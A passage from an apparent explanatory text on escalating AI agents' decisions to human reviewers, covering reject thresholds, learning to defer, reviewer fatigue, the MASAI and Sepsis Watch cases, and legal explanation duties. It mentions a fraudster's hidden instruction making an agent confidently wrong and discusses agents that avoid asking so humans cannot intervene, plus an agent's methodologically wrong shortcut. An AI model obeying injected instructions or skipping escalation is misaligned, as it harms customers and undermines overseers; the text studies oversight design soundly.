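The insurer rarely knows *p*. If it relies on the agent's own estimate, it depends on the agent's calibration, which is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches how often the agent is right.

Suppose the agent reports a 2% chance of error when the true chance is 10%. With the 4% threshold, it keeps the claim, and the average loss is 10% of $2,000, or $200. A review would have cost $20 and left an average loss of $60 from the reviewer's own mistakes, for a total of $80. The insurer therefore loses an average of $120 more on each such claim than it would with a review, and its reviewers can't alert it to the problem because they never see these claims.

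Not every error in *p* matters, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system following Chow's rule needs only to determine which side of the threshold a case falls on. With a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the chance of a yes is 88% or 96%. The insurer's agent could report 0.5% instead of 3% without doing harm. At the 23% threshold, even reporting 2% instead of 10% would do no harm.

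When the estimates are wrong near the threshold, a single cut-off for all cases may not be best. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule then no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejected cases, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. An insurer that knows its agent is overconfident about corrosion could set a lower threshold for those claims.

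The insurer could also ignore the agent's estimate and use the rate at which staff overturned similar refusals. This works well for corrosion. Staff overturned 22 of 60 refusals, so the true rate is plausibly between about 26% and 49%, which is above both thresholds. But they overturned only 1 of 60 deadline refusals, so the true rate there could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 9%. The insurer can't yet tell whether that rate is above or below 4%, so it should keep reviewing deadline refusals until it has reviewed a few hundred.

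### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that the reviewer decides the claim afresh. If she starts from the agent's refusal, her value depends on *c*, the share of its errors that she catches. Provided she overturns no sound decisions, a review is worthwhile when

*p × c × L > r*

If an error again costs $2,000 and a review $20, a reviewer who catches half the errors should see every claim with a chance of error above 2%. A reviewer who catches 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, should see only claims with a chance above about 7.4%. Reviews by people who catch fewer errors are less valuable, so fewer claims are worth sending to them.

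*h* also has to be the reviewer's error rate on the claims she actually receives. These are harder than average, so a figure from her ordinary work will be too low. The cost of a review has to include the customer's wait as well as the reviewer's wages. The reviewer also has to be available.

The most serious problem comes from using averages. Suppose an agent is about to pay $1 million into a new account. The cost of a review is negligible compared with that sum, so the threshold is practically the reviewer's error rate, *h*, or 3%. An agent that reports a 1% chance of error would make the payment without asking for a review. This is correct under the formula, because a reviewer who is wrong 3% of the time would do worse deciding alone.

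Few insurers would accept that, and with good reason. Nobody has seen enough million-dollar payments to know that the chance is 1% rather than 5%, and a fraudster's hidden instruction could make the agent confident and wrong. Records of past mistakes help the insurer adjust its threshold for refusals, but even one mistaken payment of this size may be unacceptable.

The insurer can also require both the agent and the reviewer to approve the payment, an option the formula leaves out. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong 0.03% of the time (1% × 3%), and the average loss would fall from $10,000 to $300. But they might both miss the same forged invoice, so the savings would be smaller, though still easily enough to pay for a review.

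For irreversible actions, then, an organisation needs fixed rules that apply however confident the agent is, and a control layer like Tallam's to enforce them. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) gives another reason to keep that layer outside the agent. It may be impossible to prove that an agent will never attempt a bad payment, because it forms its plans as it runs, but engineers can verify a small, separate program that blocks the payment.

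### Teaching a system to pass cases on

An insurer might know how many claims its staff can handle even if it can't put a price on a mistake. In *selective classification*, the organisation limits the share of cases that the system may pass on, instead of setting a cost for each one. Suppose the system would be wrong about 50 of 1,000 claims, and the insurer lets it pass on 200. If it passes on the 200 with the lowest confidence scores, and these include 34 of the 50 mistakes, it makes only 16 mistakes in the other 800, so its error rate falls from 5% to 2%.

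This method only requires the agent to rank claims correctly by their chance of error. An agent that reported half the true chance of error for every claim would still pick the same 200. But the limit of 200 doesn't depend on how many claims need a person, and after a hard frost 600 might need one.

*Conformal prediction* comes with a mathematical guarantee, though a narrower one than it first appears. For the insurer, it would work like this:

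1. Staff set aside some old claims whose right answers they know and which played no part in the agent's training.
2. They score how badly the agent's output fits the right answer in each. If it gave the right answer a probability of 70%, the score might be 0.3.
3. They find the score that 90% of the old claims don't exceed, with a small correction for the number of claims.
4. For a new claim, they list every answer ("pay", "refuse" or both) whose score would not exceed that limit.

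If the new claim comes from the same mix as the old ones, the list will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. This holds however the model works and however poorly calibrated it is, which makes the method attractive for opaque systems. The agent can act when the list has one answer and escalate when it has two or none.

However, the 90% applies to all claims together, including those the agent passes on. A list with both answers always contains the right one. If 200 of 1,000 lists have both answers, all 100 permitted mistakes can fall among the other 800, and the agent can be wrong about 12.5% of the claims it decides alone. The guarantee also doesn't cover each kind of claim separately. If a fifth of all claims involve corrosion, the lists could be right for 97% of ordinary claims and only 62% of corrosion claims and still average 90%. The insurer would most like to have the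 guarantee after the frost, but it no longer holds then because the new claims come from a different mix than the old ones.

Selective classification and conformal prediction don't account for who receives the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed *learning to defer*, in which engineers train a system to make the final decisions as good as possible, whether the system or a person makes them. Their example is a model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, and does badly on the kind that has no pigment. A system that deferred based only on its own uncertainty would pass those cases to the doctor, but the system should keep them if the doctor is even worse at them.

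Madras and colleagues proved that the older approach is a special case of theirs, in which the person's expected loss is the same for every case. They also point out that if a reviewer is biased against some group, a less biased model should pass her fewer of that group's cases. They had trouble getting data on real decisions, so they tested the method partly with simulated decision-makers.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned deferring into one more answer that the system can give. The insurer's agent would choose among "pay", "refuse" and "defer", with probabilities that add up to one. During training, each old claim adds a penalty of

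*−log(probability of the right answer) − e × log(probability of "defer")*

where *e* is 1 if the expert got that claim right and 0 if she didn't. A low probability makes a large penalty, so the system learns to favour "defer" on the kinds of claim that the expert usually gets right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that a sufficiently flexible system with enough data will defer exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system is. If each question to the expert has a cost, the result is the threshold rule again.

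Training the two parts together also helps a model that is too simple to be good at everything. If the insurer's staff almost never make mistakes about pipes, the model should leave pipes to them and learn to handle storm damage. A model trained alone to handle both may end up poor at both, and no threshold chosen later will fix that.

More recent work covers systems that can defer to several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces this research from 2023 onwards, including methods that defer to a population of experts. An insurer might use such a method to send burst-pipe claims to a former plumber and suspicious invoices to a fraud specialist. It would need a record of each person's past decisions and the correct answers, but correct answers are scarce when many refused customers never appeal.

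### More doubtful cases than reviewers

The threshold rule treats each claim separately, as if a reviewer were always available. Foster describes supervising many agents as a problem of allocating limited attention. An organisation that can't review every case above the threshold has to choose among them, and the cases the agent is least sure of aren't necessarily the best ones to review.

The expected saving from a review, before paying for the reviewer's time, is *(p − h) × L*. In this invented example, the manager has 45 minutes left in her day and four cases waiting:

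| Proposed action | Agent wrong | Reviewer wrong | Loss if wrong | Review time | Expected saving | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a large sum into a new account | 5% | 3% | $40,000 | 25 min | $800 | $32 |
| Refuse a claim because of corrosion | 30% | 5% | $2,000 | 20 min | $500 | $25 |
| Refuse a claim over a missed deadline | 6% | 2% | $2,000 | 5 min | $80 | $16 |
| Pay for a broken window | 40% | 5% | $100 | 10 min | $35 | $3.50 |

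If she reviews the most doubtful cases first, she gets through the window, the corrosion and the deadline, saves $615 on average, and has no time for the large payment. She should instead rank the cases by savings per minute, which puts the window last even though the agent is least sure about it. She then reviews the payment and the corrosion and saves $1,300.

A full queue also raises the cost of a review, because each minute the manager spends on one claim is taken from the next best one, where it would save $16. A 20-minute review therefore costs $320, and the threshold for a corrosion refusal rises to 5% + 16% = 21%. After a storm it would rise further, and the insurer would knowingly let the agent make more mistakes. But the insurer could then compare the cost of the shortage of review time with the cost of adding another reviewer or making the agent work more slowly.

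The ranking is accurate only if the estimates behind it are. An insurer won't discover that it ranked some claims too low unless it also reviews a few low-ranked claims at random.

### Reviewers who tire

So far, we have assumed that reviewing cases doesn't make a reviewer less effective. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) assumes instead that reviews tire the reviewer, and calculates how many reviews an agent should request.

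Turan collected 125 actions that a programming agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, and deliberately included many that are hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 as actions to block. A guard program gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest, and escalated everything at or above a cut-off. Mistakes had these costs:

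| Turan's label | Cost if the guard allows it | Cost if the guard escalates it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

If an action is either safe or should be blocked, these penalties mean the guard should escalate it rather than allow it when the chance of danger is above 2%, because escalating carries a penalty of 1 either way and allowing a dangerous action carries a penalty of 50. The guard was nowhere near good enough to be 98% sure that an action was safe, so the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything. To let no dangerous action through, it had to escalate practically all the safe ones too. Turan acknowledges that the figure of 50 was a choice and that a lower one would change this result.

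The costs in the table take for granted that the reviewer gets escalated cases right. Turan then dropped that assumption and gave her a capacity, *C*. She makes no mistakes in her first *C* reviews, and after that

*reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (number of reviews − C)*

until it reaches 0.2, where it stays. With a capacity of 25, she catches everything up to the 25th review, 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. Escalating everything was no longer the safest policy:

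| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This study models fatigue with a formula instead of measuring it in people, and Turan says plainly that the result follows from the formula. Real people's vigilance does fall over a session, as it did among the testers who approved coding commands for Anthropic, but nobody has shown that the decline follows this formula. The formula also overestimates vigilance at the start, since those testers missed most dangerous commands even when they were fresh. An insurer therefore shouldn't take 64% or 72% as a target.

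The labels are uncertain as well. To see how much reviewers would agree on which actions are risky, Turan had a language model play three characters, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. They agreed only moderately. The pragmatic character called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. This shows that a model's verdicts change when its prompt gives it a different attitude to risk, but it doesn't show how much human engineers would disagree.

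The threshold rule still needs a correction. If each review makes the next one worse, the rule should also count the mistakes a review will cause later, because an unnecessary question about a safe action makes the reviewer more likely to misjudge a dangerous one that follows. It also makes sense to put the most important cases at the start of a shift.

The problem, though, is the number of reviews per person, not the total. By Turan's own formula, five reviewers, each with a capacity of 25, could check all 125 actions without a mistake. An organisation that can afford them doesn't have to leave a third of the actions unchecked.

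### Breast scans read once or twice

Sweden's MASAI trial, which included about 106,000 women, tested using an AI risk score to decide how many radiologists should read a mammogram. The software scored scans from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and the usual two read those that scored 10.

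*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in January. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with the usual two readers. With AI, screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women who didn't have cancer.

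Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 and 93 interval cancers and a 44% drop in radiologists' reading work. If every scan used to take two readings and most now take one, that drop means about 12% of scans still got two.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the difference between 82 and 93 as a 12% reduction. That claims too much, because a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that the new method was at most 20% worse, and they did. The higher share of cancers found is better evidence of an improvement.

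This is encouraging for people who must work with systems they can't explain. The programme could give a scan that scored 10 a second reader without knowing the reason for the score. It needed good evidence that the scores put the right scans in the top group, and two years of follow-up to see which cancers it had missed.

Few agents are designed as cautiously as this system, in which a radiologist read every scan and the score decided only whether a second person would also read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial can't separate the benefit of those marks from the benefit of the routing.

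The result may not hold elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* stresses that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, has shown that AI support finds more cancers. A software update can also change what a score means. When researchers compared two versions of a model on the same kind of scans, the newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. Both gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers. If a hospital requires two readers for scans that score 10, a vendor update that changes the scores also changes which scans get two readers, without the hospital having decided to change its threshold.

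An earlier system, CoDoC, came closer to learning to defer. Google DeepMind (2023) presented it as a way to work out when a diagnostic AI is more accurate than clinicians and when it should leave the case to them. On data from a British screening programme, it gave 25% fewer false alarms than two readers with an arbitrator, without missing a larger share of cancers. But Google DeepMind described the medical setting as hypothetical. MASAI is stronger evidence because its routing determined what happened to real patients.

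### Agents that have to ask

A mammogram gets one score, and then a fixed rule determines who reads it. The insurer's agent has to make uncertain judgments during its work, many of which no outside rule will flag. When it takes "corrosion" to mean a slow leak, for example, it has to recognize by itself that it is making an assumption.

To judge whether an agent asks at the right steps, we need to measure both how often it asks when it should and how often it asks when it doesn't need to. An agent that always asks is useless even though it scores 100% on the first rate, because it also scores 100% on the second.

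Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, studied how an agent might learn which cases to hand to a person. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask. At the same time, without seeing that choice, the human chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

| | The human trusts | The human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | The agent's action goes ahead | The agent's action goes ahead |
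| The agent asks | The agent's action goes ahead | The human can let it go ahead, replace it or shut the agent down |

In Overman and Bayati's model, the human can intervene only if the agent asks. They chose this restriction to represent situations where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible, so intervention depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

Their main theorem is that, under two conditions, an agent that gains by acting instead of asking at some point can't thereby make the human worse off. The first condition is that the game has a particular structure, which mathematicians call a Markov potential game. In such a game, each player's interests divide into two parts:

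*agent's value = shared score + a part that the agent's choices don't affect*

*human's value = shared score + a part that the human's choices don't affect*

If the agent gains when it stops asking, the whole gain must come from the shared score, because the agent's choices can't affect the other part of its own total. The human gains the same amount from the shared score. The other part of her total can depend on what the agent does, but if it doesn't shrink when the agent asks less, which is the second condition, she can't lose overall.

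The second condition is restrictive because it rules out a human who benefits from answering the agent's questions. Research on lost skills suggests that answering them might keep the claims manager in practice. If so, an agent that stops asking could harm her in a way the shared score doesn't include.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same goal. In Overman and Bayati's experiments, both lose a lot when the agent does something unsafe and a little whenever it asks or the human oversees. The theorem is then almost trivial, because whatever is good for one player is by definition good for the other. Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as a specification that designers should build to, which is fair, but the hard part is then writing the shared goal. For example, an agent that the insurer rewards for closing claims quickly doesn't meet the conditions.

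They also proved a weaker result for players whose interests differ slightly. If the two values never differ by more than some amount, and the agent gains more than twice that amount by acting alone, the human gains as well. So if the insurer knew that the difference never exceeded $50, it could welcome any change worth more than $100 to the agent, but it could not tell from a smaller gain whether it would benefit too.

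In the first experiment, an agent crossed a grid containing lava that was absent during its original training. The human knew which moves were unsafe but not the way to the goal, and corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. The penalty was 50 points for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for a question and an intervention. If points lost to detours are ignored, the threshold rule would have the agent ask when the chance of stepping into lava was above 0.4% (0.2 ÷ 50). After training, the agent never entered the lava, and the agent asked and the human intervened at 28.2% of steps, down from about half. Evidently, a reviewer who can recognise harm can prevent it without knowing how to do the agent's job.

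The second experiment used 144 office and household tasks in which the user's instructions left something out. In one, the user asks the agent to place a first trade on Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, without saying what to buy or how much. One language model played the agent and another played the human. On 30 tasks the pair hadn't practised, the trained agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. The pair's average score rose from about −20 before training to +8.4 afterwards.

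This shows that a language model can learn to ask selectively, at least in short tasks with two or three decisions. We can learn little from it about real reviewers, since no person took part. The researchers had also marked the risky steps in advance and set a penalty for each, so training could correct the agent whenever it failed to ask. The insurer has no such marks, so it may not find out that the agent should have asked about the word "corrosion" until a customer appeals. If she never does, the agent will appear to have been right not to ask.

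Agents that can ask well therefore still need the fixed triggers and separate control program of an ordinary escalation path, because nobody in this game can stop an agent that doesn't ask. The game also has only two players, the insurer and its agent, so it leaves out the customer with the fallen ceiling. If both players gain when she gives up on her claim, they can share a goal perfectly, meet every condition of the theorem, and agree that the agent didn't need to ask.

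## Who decides what counts as an acceptable explanation

When an agent asks for help, someone has to decide what explanation should come with the case. The claims manager, the customer and the engineers might judge the same explanation differently because they would use it for different things.

The manager has to sign or stop a proposed refusal, so she needs to know which clause and which facts to check. The customer may want to contest the refusal, so she needs to know which fact or inference to dispute. The engineers may have to repair the agent, so they need its exact inputs and a run they can replay. An explanation such as "The policy excludes slow leaks and your invoice mentions corrosion" gives the customer most of what she needs, but it contains almost nothing the engineers can use.

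In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman finds a similar split in published goals for explainable AI. Engineers want to control and improve a system, users want to know when it will work, and policymakers want to protect people from bias and give them some say. In practice, the engineers' needs usually come first. Newman describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations, most of which used explanations internally, mainly to help engineers check models for spurious patterns. When engineers call a model explainable, its explanations may therefore meet only their own needs.

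### A sepsis alarm that gives no reasons

In 2018 Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model, in its emergency department. Every hour, the model estimates how likely each adult patient is to develop sepsis within the next four hours. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) give their reasons for building it without trying to make its scores explainable.

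Their most convincing reason is that hospitals follow a standard treatment for sepsis whatever its cause, so knowing why a score was high would rarely change what the doctor did next. They also point out that medicine has no single accepted definition of sepsis, and that experts reviewing the same patients often disagree about who has it. Doctors also already act on laboratory tests without understanding how they work, because they know how often the tests are wrong and trust the regulators who check them.

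The first reason applies only to acting on the score, not to insurance. A sudden burst and a slow leak may need the same repair, but the policy covers only one of them, so the claims manager has to know the cause.

The Duke team offered evidence instead of explanations. The team compared the model with other methods on the hospital's own records and showed doctors cases the model had caught and missed. Clinicians reviewed patients' charts to choose the score that would count as high risk. Four clinical experts then tried the system during a three-month silent period before launch. The team also registered a clinical trial in advance, appointed an outside safety board, and discussed turning the system off if it didn't improve care.

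Staff received a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, designed like a drug label. It described the model's purpose and past performance, and warned against using it in intensive care without further testing. It also stated that the model was not interpretable and did not provide a rationale for high scores.

How much explanation an output needs depends partly on what happens next. At Duke, the threshold for high risk was a score of 60%, and only about one in five patients flagged at that level were true cases. That would be alarming if the model started treatment by itself, but a high score led a nurse to look at the patient's record and phone a doctor, who made the decision.

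### What the doctors and nurses wanted to know

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with seven doctors and eight nurses who worked with Sepsis Watch. Clinicians found it hard to trust an alert about a patient who didn't look ill, and some doctors wanted to know how and why the model had made its prediction. Doctors sometimes asked the nurse on the phone, but she knew only which colour the model had given the patient.

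Several doctors instead wanted to hear about patients whose sepsis they had missed and the model had found. Such cases are evidence about the model's performance rather than an explanation of an alert, but they would help a doctor decide how seriously to take the next call.

One doctor complained that whenever they ordered blood cultures, which test for infection, a call from Sepsis Watch followed about an hour later. If the pattern was real, the model was partly picking up the doctor's own suspicion. Showing that the model was accurate wouldn't resolve the complaint, since a model that relies on doctors' suspicions could be accurate without giving them new information. An explanation of what drove the score would have been useful to both the doctor and the people who could change the model.

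The nurses filled the gap themselves. Before calling a doctor, they read the notes and test results in the patient's record, a step the designers hadn't planned for. They grouped several patients into one call and avoided calling just before a shift change. They often began with a few facts from the record, to show that they had looked, and then asked whether the doctor was considering sepsis. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call this repair work, which a new system makes necessary and organisations tend to overlook.

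So the doctors did get an explanation, but the nurse was explaining why the patient might have sepsis, not why the model had raised the alarm. Sendak and colleagues conclude that model outputs can go unexplained but that "clinical decisions do require explanations and justifications".

This arrangement caused problems. Nurses who were uneasy about calling with so little information sometimes waited for more to appear in the record, although the model could predict sepsis well within a patient's first hour. Doctors complained of interruptions. The calls also reversed the usual hierarchy, as Royer (2020) notes in a summary of *Repairing Innovation*. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that she didn't argue when a doctor wasn't worried about sepsis, because the doctor had seen the patient and she hadn't. A nurse who can't say why the model disagrees with the doctor is poorly placed to argue.

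It's also hard to tell how much the model contributed to the results. According to Royer, hospital managers reported a dramatic improvement in care, but Elish and Watkins wondered whether the improvement came from the alerts or from the calls, which kept doctors thinking about sepsis. Most of the published account comes from people who developed the system, and four of the 15 interviewees had helped to design it. The Duke case is good evidence that clinicians can work with an unexplained score if somebody has time to put it in context, but weaker evidence that the score was better left unexplained.

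### Radiologists who had to question the tool themselves

Few hospitals assign a team of nurses to act as intermediaries between an opaque tool and the doctor. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed three departments of a large American hospital where radiologists used AI tools directly to diagnose breast cancer and lung cancer and to assess children's bone age. In all three, the tool's result often differed from the radiologist's first opinion and came with no explanation, which made the radiologist less certain.

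Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly used the results in their final judgments. They had developed what Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices", ways of relating the tool's results to their own knowledge. These practices took a lot of time, and the radiologists were already overworked. In the other two departments, radiologists either ignored the results or accepted them without much reflection.

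Lebovitz and colleagues found that similar professionals in one hospital can respond very differently when a tool gives no reasons. They studied how radiologists worked, so their findings don't show that the lung diagnoses were more accurate. An organisation that buys an unexplained tool should expect to pay for the work of questioning it. If the insurer gives its manager neither reasons nor the time to look for them, she will probably do what the other two departments did.

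### When the method is part of the result

At Duke, a correct alert was useful regardless of how the model produced it. The fruit-fly laboratory that Passi and Singh observed had a stricter standard. The agent that used one fly to represent the whole group produced acceptable numbers, but the lead researcher, Ryo, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Scientists have to defend how they obtained a result, and the agent's shortcut discarded the variation between flies that made the measurement meaningful.

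They accept more than one method, though. In another task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as swing (in the air) or stance (on the ground). The simplest way is to smooth the leg's recorded speed and count anything above 20 millimetres per second as swing. Ryo likes this rule because he can see it as a line on a graph. He would also accept a trained classifier that used the fly's posture and the neighbouring video frames, even though its rule would be harder to see.

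Whichever method the agent uses, the scientist needs to know that it analysed the right signal, prepared the data properly, matched its labels to the right frames, and left out periods when the fly was standing still or grooming, because the labels are meaningless then. These conditions are a good model for a minimum explanation, because a scientist can check them from the data and the record of the run, without an account of the agent's inner workings.

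The laboratory's scientists also argued about how much of the method to write into the agent's instructions. Their supervisor, Rachel, worried that detailed instructions would "smuggle a solution" into a test of the agent's ability. An insurer isn't testing its agent's ability, so it can tell the agent exactly which facts to establish before refusing a claim. In one small trial at the laboratory, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but detailed ones cost more to run.

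### What members of the public chose

Experts in these cases decided what they themselves needed. For *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) organised two citizens' juries in England to find out what the public would accept. Each jury had 18 members, who spent five days considering three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. They voted for the system they preferred in each of four situations: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which offenders to offer rehabilitation.

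The jurors favoured accuracy for the two medical decisions, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for the other two. Those who favoured accuracy mentioned the harm a wrong decision could do to people. Those who favoured explanations said that people could learn from them and improve their prospects, and that biases would be easier to find and correct.

These answers are consistent with the difference between acting on a decision and contesting it. A stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment soon, while a rejected job applicant can use a reason to dispute the decision or do better next time. By this reasoning, the customer with the fallen ceiling is more like the applicant than the patient.

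However, the jurors faced a forced choice. According to HeRC, a health research centre at the University of Manchester, they were asked whether people should always get an explanation even if that made decisions less accurate. Jurors who chose accuracy may still want an explanation when it doesn't reduce accuracy. In *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, McGrath (2021) reanalysed the findings and saw ambivalence where the official report had described clear preferences. Thirty-six jurors also can't represent a whole country, though five days of discussion probably make their views better informed than answers to a quick poll.

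### What the law requires

Lawmakers have also set minimum requirements for explanations. In some fields, people already have a legal right to an explanation, although philosophers disagree about whether they have a moral right to one.

American lenders have had such a duty since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an application must give its specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying she missed the required score isn't enough. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender considered or scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help her. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is an adequate reason.

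This standard requires explanations to be faithful but asks for very little detail. It helps an applicant who can see that the lender has her address history wrong, but it does less for one who thinks length of residence is a poor predictor of repayment. The regulation has no exception for complex models, so a lender that can't identify the main reasons for its model's decisions can't lawfully use the model to refuse applicants, however accurate it is.

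In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided by the EU Court of Justice in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The court held that the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of how the assessment had used her data to reach its result, in terms clear enough for her to challenge it. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides what she may see.

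This right concerns automated decisions. If the insurer's manager really decides each claim, the insurer may owe the customer less explanation of the agent. Improving human oversight could therefore weaken the customer's legal position.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers part of that gap, because it also applies when a person makes the decision using a high-risk system's output. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Like Article 14, it probably doesn't cover household claims, because they aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

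Article 13 of the Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it properly, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limits. Like the oversight duties in Article 14, this requirement won't apply to the listed uses until December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which was due to apply from August 2026. But it depends on rules for classifying systems as high-risk that also seem to have been postponed, so it's unclear how much anyone can use it before December 2027.

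Under the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 American statute, some software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends that developers describe the software's inputs, logic, data and test results in plain language. The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026, but the condition itself comes from the statute.

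The FDA generally regulates software that fails the condition as a medical device, and its maker may have to show the agency that it is safe and effective. The 2022 version of the guidance gave software that detects sepsis and alerts clinicians as an example of a device. In effect, a developer can give the regulator evidence to check instead of giving clinicians reasons to check. Such evidence can't replace an explanation for a borrower refused credit in the United States, because a regulator's approval of the model wouldn't tell her what to dispute.

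### Setting a minimum explanation

The insurer could let experienced staff define the minimum a file must contain, and then test whether that minimum is enough. Several steps in the following procedure come from Duke or the fly laboratory. The others are proposals, and the full sequence is untested.

1. List the kinds of decision the agent makes. For each, name the people who may have to act on it, contest it or repair the agent. (Proposal, based on the different purposes that Newman describes.)
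2. Ask experienced staff which facts they need before they can sign. (Duke's clinicians chose the information to show beside each risk level.)
3. Turn their answers into conditions that someone can check against the record. (The laboratory's scientists judge agents' work in this way.)
4. Collect old cases whose right answers are known. Include mistakes the agent really made, and some correct results that it reached by a bad route. (Duke's clinicians reviewed old charts to set their threshold. Choosing cases for their errors is a proposal.)
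5. Give these cases to experts who didn't write the conditions, with explanations of different lengths. Count the errors they catch and the sound decisions they overturn. (Proposal.)
6. Give the customer's version to people outside the company, and see whether they can tell what to dispute in a wrongful refusal. (Proposal.)
7. Run the agent for a trial period in which its output affects nobody. (Duke did this for three months.)
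8. Write down the agent's known limits and the conditions for stopping it. (Duke's Model Facts sheet did this.) Repeat the tests whenever the agent changes. (Proposal.)

In the fifth step, the insurer measures whether an explanation is acceptable. Suppose experts review 40 wrongful refusals. They catch 12 when they have only the draft letter, 26 when the file also quotes the evidence and lists the missing facts, and 27 when it adds the agent's full reasoning. If they overturn equally few sound refusals each time, the second version is the best candidate for the minimum acceptable explanation. With 40 cases, its true catch rate is plausibly between 50% and 78%, compared with 18% to 45% for the letter alone. The test is too small to show whether adding the full reasoning helps slightly, but the longer file clearly takes more time to read.

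For three kinds of decision, the insurer might end up with something like this:

| Decision | Minimum for the manager | Minimum for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a small claim | Nothing for each claim, but a full file for those in a random sample | The amount and how the insurer calculated it |
| Refuse a claim under a policy exclusion | The clause, the exact line of evidence, and any fact the clause depends on that no document gives | The same clause and evidence in plain words, and what new evidence could change the decision |
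| Pay a large sum into a new account | The original request, and proof that someone confirmed it by another route | A notice of the change, sent to her old contact details |

In every row, engineers need at least exact copies of the inputs, the version of the agent, and a log from which they can replay the run.

### Where expert judgement falls short

Experts may not agree on what is enough. Suppose two claims specialists each judge 100 explanations, each accepts 80, and they give the same verdict on 80. That sounds like good agreement, but two people who accepted 80% at random would agree on 68 (64 that both accept and 4 that both reject). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

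*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

If the specialists disagree because one of them wants to see the plumber's report, the insurer can add it to the file. If they disagree about whether a corroded pipe that bursts overnight counts as a slow leak, the insurer has to decide what its policy means, because a longer explanation won't settle the question. It should then tell the customer that the refusal of her claim depended on that interpretation. Duke's team similarly had to choose one definition of sepsis before it could train a model to predict the condition.

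Experts can also accept a plausible falsehood. Persuasive explanations can make reviewers miss more errors, and specialists may be especially comfortable with one that matches a pattern they have seen many times, as experienced claims handlers have with corroded pipes that leaked slowly. Tests with known errors help, but they contain only the kinds of error that somebody has already found. To find other kinds, the insurer would have to investigate some refusals from scratch, including those whose explanations satisfied everyone, as the fly laboratory did when it rechecked a result that had passed.

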